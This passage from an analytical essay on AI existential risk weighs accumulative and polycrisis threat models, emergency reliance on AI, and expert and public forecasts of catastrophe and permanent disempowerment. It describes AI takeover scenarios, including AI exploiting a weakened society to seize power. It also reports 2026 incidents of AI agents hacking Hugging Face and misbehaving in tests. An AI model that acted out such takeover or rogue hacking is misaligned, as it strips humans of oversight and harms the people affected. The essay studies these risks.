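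Governments could prevent this by reserving land and energy for people, which would cost little in a very rich economy. But people would be relying on a promise they could not enforce. Communities that refuse most modern technology, such as the Amish, might preserve skills that everyone else had lost and make a later recovery easier. They too would need someone to protect their claim to the land.

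## Smaller disasters that add up to a permanent loss

Humanity could also lose control through a series of disasters, even if it could have recovered from any one of them. A pandemic might leave a country's hospitals and government so weakened that a cyberattack two years later did far more harm than it otherwise would have. Someone who assessed each disaster separately could correctly judge each one recoverable and still miss the permanent loss they cause together.

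### Decisive and accumulative risk

Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, the cause is a sudden, enormous event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a trigger it might otherwise have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

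Her example takes place in 2040. Disinformation has made rational public debate almost impossible, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-led one. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and distrust makes it harder to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

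Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries even as society becomes more fragile overall. This would make the danger hard to notice, because each recovery would look like evidence that society could cope.

She considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before and humanity has survived and recovered. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as Covid showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. That is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but it doesn't explain why the collapse would last. The survivors of her 2040 wars would still have farmland and libraries, and probably a lot of working machinery. The accumulative hypothesis needs a further reason why they couldn't rebuild if it is to show that the loss would be permanent.

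### How harms could make each other worse

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) gives some possible reasons why smaller disasters could add up to a permanent loss. A polycrisis is a group of crises that make each other worse. The paper claims that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that these harms will do much more damage together than they would separately, and that the result will cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

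Bales starts from a fairly familiar world in which no single actor dominates, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI agent has unlimited ambitions. The harms include cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, accidents and unemployment.

Smaller disasters interact mainly by reducing society's ability to respond. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest that weakens the state. Repeated attacks could use up money and staff, as Covid did in the United Kingdom, where the health system had little spare capacity at the worst times. Rich people could pay for private hospitals and guarded homes, so they might see less need to act. Disinformation could prevent people from agreeing on what the problem is.

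A society could recover from all of this if it had a few years without new crises. Bales therefore describes three ways a polycrisis could become permanent. Power could become concentrated in a few hands, control could pass to competing AI systems that no human directs, or AI systems could take over. Earlier sections cover all three outcomes, so the polycrisis mostly adds new ways to reach them.

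Earlier damage makes the biggest difference to the risk of AI takeover. If a weakened society had already given AI systems most of its power, they would need less ability to seize the rest, and trying would be less risky for them. Bales mentions a theory that the Spanish conquered parts of South America more easily than North America because power was more concentrated there, so a single successful strike could capture much more of it.

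Bales only aims to show that this is plausible enough to investigate. He compares his approach to NASA studying how a mission could fail without claiming that it will. He deliberately leaves out most of the ways AI could help, such as improving cyber defense. He acknowledges that a dramatic accident could lead to careful regulation, which would reduce other harms. Because he focuses on cases that go badly, his argument can't show whether a typical disaster would make a later catastrophe more or less likely.

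### Barak's "hot mess"

Boaz Barak guessed in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026) that if advanced AI turns out badly, the cause will be a combination of factors rather than a single incident. He calls this a "hot mess" and compares it to the First World War, which nobody intended to become a four-year global conflict.

In one version, people blame AI for job losses, and the backlash slows data center construction. Computing power becomes scarce, so companies reserve it for their most profitable customers. Then terrorists use AI in an attack that does serious but not catastrophic damage. The American government panics and keeps all new models from the public. From then on, the most advanced AI is used only for national security and for research inside AI companies. China starts its own secret program. Eventually one side thinks it has a temporary advantage and is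 tempted to strike first.

People could reverse every step before the strike, and the reaction to the terrorist attack contributes more to the war than the attack itself does. But Barak's guess is weak evidence that mixed causes are the main danger. He gives no probability, and he describes the hot mess as a catch-all category, so it could be the most likely category even if each particular mixture were improbable. His guess is also about bad outcomes in general, including ones people could recover from. He thinks AI will more likely than not turn out well.

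### From an emergency to permanent reliance on AI

Suppose a cyberattack shuts down a country's banks and hospitals for three weeks. The government declares an emergency and brings in AI systems to guard networks, ration supplies and search for suspects. A year later the banks and hospitals are working normally, but the government has kept the AI systems and many of its emergency powers. After twenty years, nobody knows how to run the country without them. A pandemic could start the same process.

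The first step requires a disaster frightening enough for courts and legislators to accept emergency powers, but not so severe that the government can't use them. Many disasters would qualify. Good Authority's *Will governments use pandemic emergency orders to expand their powers indefinitely?* notes that nearly every democratic government issued some kind of emergency order during Covid.

The government would become reliant on AI only if the systems worked better than its overstretched staff and officials trusted them. Officials might not trust AI if it had caused the disaster. But a government could restrict public access to AI while expanding its own use, as it does in Barak's story.

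For the loss to be permanent, the government then has to keep the powers and the systems after the emergency. The economist Robert Higgs described a ratchet effect, in which governments expand their powers in a crisis and never fully give them up. In *When Democracy has a Fever*, Lührmann and Rooney (2019) studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. A later version, *Autocratization by Decree*, puts the figure at 75%. If, hypothetically, 4% of democracies eroded in a normal year, a 75% increase would raise that to 7% in an emergency year, so most would still not erode. Lührmann and Rooney also warn that an emergency may be a symptom of a democracy already in trouble, in which case the emergency doesn't cause the whole difference.

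The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* gives examples of emergency measures that lasted and of others that were reversed. Hungary had been under successive states of emergency since 2015, first over migration, then Covid, then the war in Ukraine. Turkey ended its emergency after two years, but by then it had adopted a constitution that gave the president sweeping powers. India later reversed a 1970s amendment that had limited the courts' power to review emergencies. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, protesters and parliamentary staff helped stop it overnight. Some members of the security forces also hesitated, which AI systems might not do.

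*Terrorism and Democratic Recession* considers three ways terrorism could damage democracy: emergency powers, a larger repressive apparatus and populist politics. It tentatively concludes that the last two matter more than emergency powers, but warns that there is little solid evidence. If that is right, a parliament could end the emergency on time and still leave in place the surveillance systems the government had bought, which would be the greater danger.

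Even then, people could remove the AI systems. As in gradual disempowerment, the change would become permanent only if people had lost the skills to replace the systems and those who benefited from the change could block any attempt to reverse it. A second emergency would make removal harder, because few governments would dismantle their defenses during an attack.

All of this would also have to happen in so many countries that no free country was left to help the others. A pandemic is more likely to cause that than an attack on one country, because it would push many governments to adopt similar measures at once. The full chain of events is much less likely than any single step, but there would be many emergencies over a century, and each could start the chain again.

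### Disasters that make people safer

Disasters can also prevent worse ones. After the *Titanic* sank in 1912, governments drew up a treaty that required ships to have lifeboat space for everyone on board. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, and the following year they set up a direct line between their leaders and signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that aviation, nuclear energy, medicine and finance all developed standards and regulators to manage their hazards.

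In 2015, an outbreak of MERS, a disease related to Covid, killed 38 people in South Korea and exposed how slowly the country could test for a new virus. The government changed the law so that it could approve tests quickly in an emergency, and in 2020 it approved one for Covid about two weeks after the country's first case. But the reforms after MERS also gave the government more power to watch people, by letting officials collect the phone locations and card payments of anyone who might be infected.

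People learn from a disaster only if they identify its cause, someone with authority acts before the fear fades, and the lesson applies to the next danger. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that institutions can improve and still fall behind if AI's capabilities grow faster than people's ability to control them.

Competition could also keep developers from slowing down after a disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build AGI in which the winner gets almost everything, but a catastrophe would hurt the winner and the loser equally. Suppose winning is worth 100, losing is worth 0, and each side's expected loss from a catastrophe is 30, whoever wins. Winning is then worth 70 and losing −30, a difference of 100. If a small disaster leads both sides to raise their expected loss to 60, the difference is still 100, so neither has any more reason to slow down.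 If each side thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's, the disaster could even make them speed up.

This result holds only if the two sides cannot make a catastrophe less likely by slowing down. If they could, a more frightening disaster would give both a reason to slow down. According to the paper, a disaster could also change the race if it was severe enough to make governments hold developers liable for the harm they cause.

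### Responses to the incidents of 2026

The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 were a small test of whether people learn from such events. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and announced stricter isolation and monitoring, aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. But according to *OpenAI запроваджує нові запобіжні заходи після витоку даних Hugging Face* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, company representatives said the measures were not a direct response to the Hugging Face attack and attributed them partly to the hacking ability of the forthcoming Astra model.

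By November 18, OpenAI was monitoring all internal use of its models with tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Such monitoring would have covered the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has also agreed to give four outside organizations access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.

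The American government has mostly relied on voluntary promises. In September six companies signed a White House accord that commits them to internal controls, separate teams to check those controls, outside auditors and oversight by a committee of independent directors. They agreed to create the teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026, according to the Czech report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026). Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal means of enforcement.

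Stronger rules may follow. A federal task force is considering whether to make companies report incidents, and must make its recommendations by early February 2027. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that the task force's head, Jay Clayton, cited a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. In Europe, the AI Act already required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, but Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, warns that the Act may not cover future incidents.

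California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging at least 80 other cyber incidents involving its agents (Grande, *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*, 2026). The state wants a court to order better monitoring and secure testing, and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation (Engadget, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, which would hardly affect a company of OpenAI's size. An order to change how it tests models could matter much more.

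The incidents seem to have made some companies and governments more careful, even though nobody died. It is too early to say whether the new safeguards work, and agents misbehaved again in October and November. Reliance on AI is also increasing without any emergency. On the day of the accord, President Trump ordered a redesign of America.gov that would let people use federal services through an AI chatbot, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

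### Why treating scenarios as independent can mislead

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance of a pandemic from which people will certainly recover. If the pandemic doesn't happen, there is a 5% chance that people will later lose control permanently. The table shows the total risk of permanent loss under different assumptions about how the pandemic changes the later risk.

| Effect of the pandemic | Later risk if it happens | Later risk if it doesn't | Total risk |
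|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Weakens defenses | 15% | 5% | 7% |
| Strengthens defenses | 2% | 5% | 4.4% |
| Equally likely to weaken or strengthen them | 8.5% | 5% | 5.7% |

In the second row, the total is (20% × 15%) + (80% × 5%) = 7%. A forecaster who assumes the pandemic doesn't affect the later danger would report 5% in every case, which is 2 percentage points too low if the pandemic weakens defenses and 0.6 points too high if it strengthens them.

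With these figures, the pandemic would lower the total risk only if it strengthened defenses more than three times as often as it weakened them. This is partly because a 5% risk can't fall very far. If the later risk were 50% without a pandemic, and a pandemic were equally likely to raise it to 60% or cut it to 20%, the total risk would fall slightly, to 48%.

Forecasters who agree about everything that would happen may still disagree about a disaster's permanent share, depending on whether they count a later loss as part of the disaster's effects. In the example, the pandemic weakens defenses and raises the later risk from 5% to 15%. One forecaster might put the pandemic's permanent share at 0%, because people always recover from the pandemic itself. Another might say 10%, because the pandemic adds that much to the later risk.

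## Forecasts of AI catastrophe compared with forecasts of permanent loss

Several large studies have collected forecasts of AI catastrophe, and most define a catastrophe by the number of people it kills. A few researchers have asked about permanent loss instead, but they usually asked different people. Dividing a forecast of permanent loss by a forecast of catastrophe doesn't give the share of catastrophes that would be permanent, because the questions cover different outcomes.

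### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Roughly half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. According to an article Hadshar wrote with the institute, the participants went through four stages, revising their forecasts as they argued in teams, and could win prizes for good written explanations. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

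Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for decades, so the institute also had participants predict each other's answers and rewarded those who did it well. There is some evidence that people who are good at this make accurate short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether their long-range forecasts are accurate too.

In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of people within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left. The table gives median forecasts for 2100. The first row comes from about 30 AI experts and the others from superforecasters.

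| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction divided by catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI (AI experts) | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% | 11% |

The pathogen figures come from a separate survey after the tournament, because the institute's funders worried about spreading dangerous information.

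The superforecasters thought that nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to kill nearly everyone. These forecasts make sense if killing nearly everyone depends mainly on whether something keeps pursuing the survivors. Some participants doubted that an AI would do this, since millions of people live in very remote places and killing them would take a lot of effort for little gain. Others thought it might, to protect itself or to take their resources.

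The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 20% and the chance of extinction at 6%. Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Few changed their minds, although the institute paid people for persuading others.

### What the ratios can and can't show

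The 18% and 25% are ratios of medians, which can differ from the median forecaster's estimate of how often an AI catastrophe would lead to extinction. Suppose there are three forecasters. Ann gives a 2% chance of catastrophe and a 1% chance of extinction, Ben gives 10% and 0.1%, and Cara gives 20% and 10%. The median for catastrophe is 10% and the median for extinction is 1%, so the ratio of medians is 10%. But Ann and Cara both think half of all catastrophes would end in extinction, and Ben thinks 1% would, so the median of their ratios is 50%.

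The ratio between the superforecasters' medians for AI also rises with later deadlines, from about 1% for 2030 to 4% for 2050 and 18% for 2100. The superforecasters may have expected later AI systems to be much better at killing everyone, but the 2030 figures are so small that slight differences in rounding could change the ratio severalfold.

The 16 superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers gave a 1.82% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.088% chance of extinction, about one-twentieth as high.

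Even an accurate ratio would probably understate the permanent share for AI, because a takeover that killed half of humanity and left the rest powerless would count as a catastrophe but not as extinction. The last survivors of a disaster in the 2090s might also die after the deadline. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200 if people had built AGI by 2070.

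Who took part may explain some of the gap between the two groups. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI as a major threat to humanity, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk.

The format of the question can matter even more. In a related survey of the public, people who answered in percentages gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100. Those who answered in odds, after seeing examples of very unlikely events, gave about 1 in 30 million. When a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement asked whether experts would show the same effect, an employee replied, in a personal capacity, that it was probably weaker for people who had already thought about the subject or were used to working with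 probabilities. That seems likely, but an effect a thousand times weaker would still be large.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's near-term questions. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. Both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress.

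So this record gives little reason to prefer the superforecasters' 2.13% to the experts' 12%. It does suggest both figures could be too low, since the superforecasters who took the later survey more than quadrupled their extinction forecast when they assumed AGI by 2070. But forecasters who misjudge how quickly AI improves can still be right about how dangerous it will be.

### The 2026 expert panel

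The Forecasting Research Institute asked newer questions in its survey of May and June 2026, which also covered democracies turning authoritarian. The survey closed a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

The median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happens, is as likely as not to come by 2035.

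Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. Military systems that use AI came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. These answers are about the smaller disaster, so they don't show what forecasters think would kill hundreds of millions of people.

For a catastrophe that AI directly causes, with the same death threshold as in the tournament, the median expert's forecasts were:

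| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress would leave less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill a tenth of humanity, because some expected earlier accidents to prompt protective rules.

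Under rapid progress, the median forecast for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15%. The institute also calculated the share of this risk that each expert attributed to AI. The median share was 67%, which happens to match the median AI forecast (10%) divided by the median total forecast (15%). Under slow progress, the median share was about 30%. Some forecasters argued that AI would soon be involved in almost any catastrophe, which would make it hard to say which ones it caused.

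Combining the 2% and the 10% into one forecast requires a probability of rapid progress, which Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* does not provide. In an earlier survey, the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match to reality. The experts were predicting their colleagues' opinions, so one who was certain that progress would be slow could still answer 23% if they expected that share of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The institute corrected its wording after critics pointed this out.

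Probabilities are much higher under a different definition of catastrophe. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that MIT researchers questioned 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The experts judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to reach that level by 2030. According to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they still put the probability for centralization of power above 10% after allowing for practical safety measures.

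The MIT definition, unlike the Forecasting Research Institute's, can include a loss of control in which no one dies. But it also includes expensive accidents whose damage people could repair within a few years. Neither study included a question about whether the harm would be permanent.

### Surveys that ask about permanent loss

AI Impacts, a research organization, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In the 2023 survey, it asked them for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question did not specify a time frame. The 1,321 people who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

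AI Impacts published the next edition in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published at leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. On the same general question, the median answer was now 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

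The median doubled, but the mean hardly changed. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can rise from 5% to 10% when only a few people change their minds. Across all three versions of the question in the new edition, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%. If a couple of dozen of those had given a lower figure, the median would have been below 10%.

The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts a similar question, about the risk by 2050 of extinction or a comparably permanent and serious loss of human control over the future. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors put the risk at 60% to 80%. Others thought it was low, and a third group said nobody knew enough to estimate it.

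The median estimate was higher among people who work on existential risk than among AI Impacts' respondents. In February 2026, leaders and researchers attending the Summit on Existential Security estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Their estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine gave 70% or more. The question didn't specify AI as the cause.

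### Problems with wording and selection

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 AI Impacts survey because he thought many of its questions assumed a doomer's perspective. He also objects in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that most respondents probably don't analyze the risk carefully. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher, took part but regretted it because the survey didn't specify how AI would cause extinction.

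The second complaint matters a great deal for forecasts of permanent loss. A respondent who imagines a pandemic and one who imagines a worldwide dictatorship have to think about very different obstacles to recovery, but each gives a single percentage. Readers can't tell from it whether the respondent considered recovery at all.

There is good evidence that wording affects the answers. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some researchers specifically about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control AI. Their median estimate was 10%, twice the median for the broader question, even though the broader question includes that cause. The new edition has a similar puzzle. Researchers' median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but their median date for the full automation of every occupation was 2098.

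Forecasts also depend on who is surveyed. In Scientific American, AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell objected that the 2023 survey left out the main AI ethics conferences. AI Impacts has also received money from funders associated with effective altruism. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting extinction. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she says that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is.

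Portfolio notes that the new edition probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less than they used to. It isn't obvious whether including more of them would raise or lower the result.

Selection bias is a bigger problem for the February survey, because people who think existential risk is tiny rarely make a career of preventing it. Critics also pointed out that the organizers had invited people from a fairly narrow set of organizations and had given them essays about the risks to read, though many may have answered before reading them. An audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave even higher estimates, averaging 50.5% before the event began, on a question adapted from AI Impacts. These figures give some indication of what worried people believe, but they don't represent expert opinion in general.

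Portfolio mentions another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This is consistent with the AI Impacts results, because someone who puts the chance of permanent disempowerment at 10% may still worry more about disinformation this year.

### Why a count of deaths can't measure permanence

Forecasts that count deaths and forecasts that count permanent losses overlap, but each includes outcomes that the other leaves out.

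| Outcome | More than 10% of people die within five years | Permanent loss |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills a billion people, and societies rebuild | Yes | No |
| AI systems kill half of humanity and keep power | Yes | Yes |
| AI systems seize power, spare almost everyone and keep power | No | Yes |
| People hand over control peacefully and can't get it back | No | Yes |
| AI agents break into companies, and people stop them | No | No |

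Permanent loss can occur with few or no deaths, so it is not a subset of catastrophe as defined by death count, and its probability can be higher. The panel gave a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 under rapid progress. If 30% of such catastrophes were permanent, they would contribute 3 percentage points to the risk of permanent loss. An additional 8% chance of permanent loss with few or no deaths would bring the total to 11%. The permanent share of catastrophes in this example is 30%, but dividing 11% by 10% would give an impossible 110%.

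An estimate of the share of catastrophes that are permanent can look plausible and still be wrong, because the total probabilities of catastrophe and permanent loss don't determine that share, even if both are accurate. If each has a 10% probability, the share could be anything from 0% to 100%. Every catastrophe might be permanent, or every permanent loss might happen without deaths and so not count as a catastrophe.

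The published medians also differ in who answered, what causes they considered and how far ahead they looked.

| Forecasters | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | The same | 12% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | The same, with slow or rapid AI progress | 2% or 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
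| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | 10% |
| People working on existential risk, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, by 2100 | 25% |

The people in the last row were already more worried than the others, and they might have given a high number for deaths as well. Their answer therefore doesn't show that bloodless disempowerment accounts for most of the danger. To find out whether it does, researchers would need to ask the same people for the chance of a deadly catastrophe, the chance that it is permanent, and the chance of permanent loss without one.

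Forecasts would also need to define disempowerment. One respondent to the February survey put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another wouldn't consider people disempowered if their considered preferences still had a major influence on events. Someone else wondered how much control most people have over their lives even now.

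A smaller study suggests that forecasts can miss much of the harm people expect from AI if they set a deadline and count only extreme disasters. In spring 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of discussion. At the end, the worried group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the skeptics' was 0.12%. But the two groups gave 40% and 30% for a broader set of harms over the next thousand years, which included extinction, major falls in population and very low well-being.

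Both groups also estimated when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The worried group's median was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. So even the skeptics, who thought an existential catastrophe this century was very unlikely, expected humans to lose their leading role eventually. Whether that would be a permanent loss of control depends on whether people could take the role back, which can't be determined from a date alone.

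## Estimates that divide permanent loss by scenario

A few people have estimated both how likely different AI catastrophes are and how likely each is to be permanent. One of the most detailed attempts is *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, the 2023 contest essay that claimed civilization would collapse if 95% of humanity died. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), who announced the contest for Open Philanthropy, asked how likely an existential catastrophe from loss of control over AGI would be if someone developed AGI by 2070.

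The essay estimates about 6%, but it attributes just as much additional risk of permanent loss to catastrophes in which people keep control of the AI, such as a pandemic that someone engineers with the AI's help. All the figures in the table assume AGI by 2070. The last row is the first row divided by the third.

| | Loss of control | Other causes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% |
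| Recoverable | 3.3% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| Any AGI catastrophe | 9.1% | 16.9% | 26.0% |
| Permanent share | 63% | 36% | 45% |

The essay's notation can mislead readers because it labels 5.7% and 6.0% as the probabilities of an existential catastrophe given each kind of cause, and describes them as roughly equal. The actual conditional probabilities are 63% and 36%, the shares of each kind of catastrophe that would be permanent. On the essay's numbers, a catastrophe from loss of control is about half as likely as one from other causes, but nearly twice as likely to be permanent.

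### How the essay reaches its totals

The 26% comes from other people's forecasts. In May 2023, users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave a 38% chance that the world's population would fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100. They gave a 46% chance that an AI failure would be the cause if that happened. Multiplying these gives about 17%. Dividing that by 65%, a probability of AGI by 2070 taken from a model by Ajeya Cotra, gives 26%.

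They divided the 26% among causes using a scenario tree built on four questions about the world in which the catastrophe happens: whether competition to build AI is intense, whether AI improves suddenly or slowly, whether one system dominates or there are several, and whether the AI is aligned with its operators. The answers can combine in 16 ways.

One combination has intense competition (60%), sudden improvement (50%), several powerful systems (40%) and misaligned AI (80%). Each probability assumes that the conditions before it hold, so this combination accounts for 60% × 50% × 40% × 80% = 9.6% of AGI catastrophes. The essay's estimate is that 70% of the catastrophes in such a world would involve loss of control. If 80% of those are unrecoverable, the highest figure the essay uses, they make up 9.6% × 70% × 80% = 5.4% of all AGI catastrophes. Multiplying by 26% gives 1.4 percentage points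 of the 5.7%.

At the other extreme, with mild competition, slow improvement and a single aligned system, they put loss of control at 1% of catastrophes. Across all 16 combinations, they attributed 35% of AGI catastrophes to loss of control and 65% to other causes. The published branches differ slightly from the essay's summary of them. For example, the branches imply a 50% chance that one system dominates, while the summary gives 54%. This makes little difference to the totals.

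### How much rests on guesses

The tree needs 15 branch probabilities, 16 estimates of how often loss of control is the cause, and 32 estimates of recoverability. The authors chose all 63 by their own judgment, used single numbers instead of ranges, and warned that they had not had time to test their claims rigorously. One of them told a reader that they should have talked to at least a few researchers instead of relying so much on published work.

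The 2023 forecasts affect only the totals. If the chance of AGI by 2070 were 95% instead of 65%, the same calculation would give about an 18% chance of catastrophe and an 8% chance of an unrecoverable one. The permanent shares would stay at 63% and 36%, because they depend entirely on the authors' guesses.

The forecasts also fit the essay's categories badly. The essay's list of other causes includes permanent dictatorship and the slow erosion of human values, but the Metaculus question counted only events that cut the population by a tenth. Forecasters asked about an "artificial intelligence failure-mode" may also have counted a pandemic that terrorists caused with AI's help as a biological catastrophe, yet the essay assigns almost two thirds of the AI total to causes like that one. Dividing by 65% is also a simplification because it assumes that no AI catastrophe could happen this century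 unless AGI arrived by 2070.

The essay finds good agreement between its 11.7% and the Metaculus forecasts. Metaculus users thought that 68% of AI catastrophes would kill at least 95% of people, and 17% × 68% is about 12%. But only the 11.7% is conditional on AGI by 2070. Adjusting for this by dividing the 12% by 65%, as the essay does elsewhere, gives about 18%.

The essay's definition of "unrecoverable" is fairly loose for dystopias and very strict for collapses. A dystopia counts if it has less than a 50% chance of returning to earlier levels within 1,000 years, so a dictatorship with a 45% chance of ending in that time would qualify. A collapse counts only if no group of survivors is large enough to sustain itself. Yet the authors defend their high figure for pandemics with their claim about a 95% loss, which would leave far too many survivors to meet that definition.

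In every combination, they assumed that at least 20% of catastrophes from other causes would be unrecoverable, partly because AI-assisted pandemics and nuclear wars seem "more likely". That is a reason to raise the probability of a catastrophe, but not the share of catastrophes that would be unrecoverable. They also thought attackers would have the advantage in an AI-made pandemic, but one reader objected that existing defenses would help there too.

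The essay's main conclusion changes if pandemics and wars are as recoverable as the evidence on rebuilding suggests. The table keeps the essay's estimates for loss of control and varies only how much of the loss from other causes is permanent.

| Permanent share for other causes | Permanent loss from other causes | Total permanent loss | Loss of control's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% (the essay's average) | 6.0% | 11.7% | 49% |
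| 20% (its minimum) | 3.4% | 9.1% | 63% |
| 5% | 0.8% | 6.5% | 87% |

A figure as low as 5% would be reasonable for pandemics and wars alone, since Rodriguez put the chance of recovering from a collapse at 97% or more. It would be too low for a worldwide dictatorship that used AI to keep power. The essay groups both together, so its 36% average may not describe either well.

### Christiano's overlapping estimates

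The alignment researcher Paul Christiano published a set of estimates in 2023 because people often asked him for the probability of a really bad outcome and he thought the question had several different answers. Young (2023), in *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, reproduces them:

- 22% for an AI takeover. This includes 15% for a takeover by systems that humans build and 7% for a later takeover by systems that those systems build.
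- 20% for the death of most humans within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete. Takeover accounts for 11 percentage points of this, and other causes, such as a more destructive war, account for 9.
- 46% for humanity irreversibly messing up its future within the same ten years.

The three figures overlap, so they shouldn't be added together. The 46% consists of the 22% for takeover, the 9% for mass death from other causes, and 15% for everything else, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments. Takeover therefore makes up about 48% of permanent loss (22 ÷ 46).

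Most people would survive in more than half of these futures, since subtracting the 20% in which most people die soon from the 46% leaves 26%.

Christiano treated the death of most people from causes other than takeover as roughly equivalent to extinction, and later said he had been imprecise. If only a tenth of those disasters were permanent, their contribution to the probability of permanent loss would fall from 9% to 0.9%. The total would fall to about 38%, and takeover's share of it would rise to 58%.

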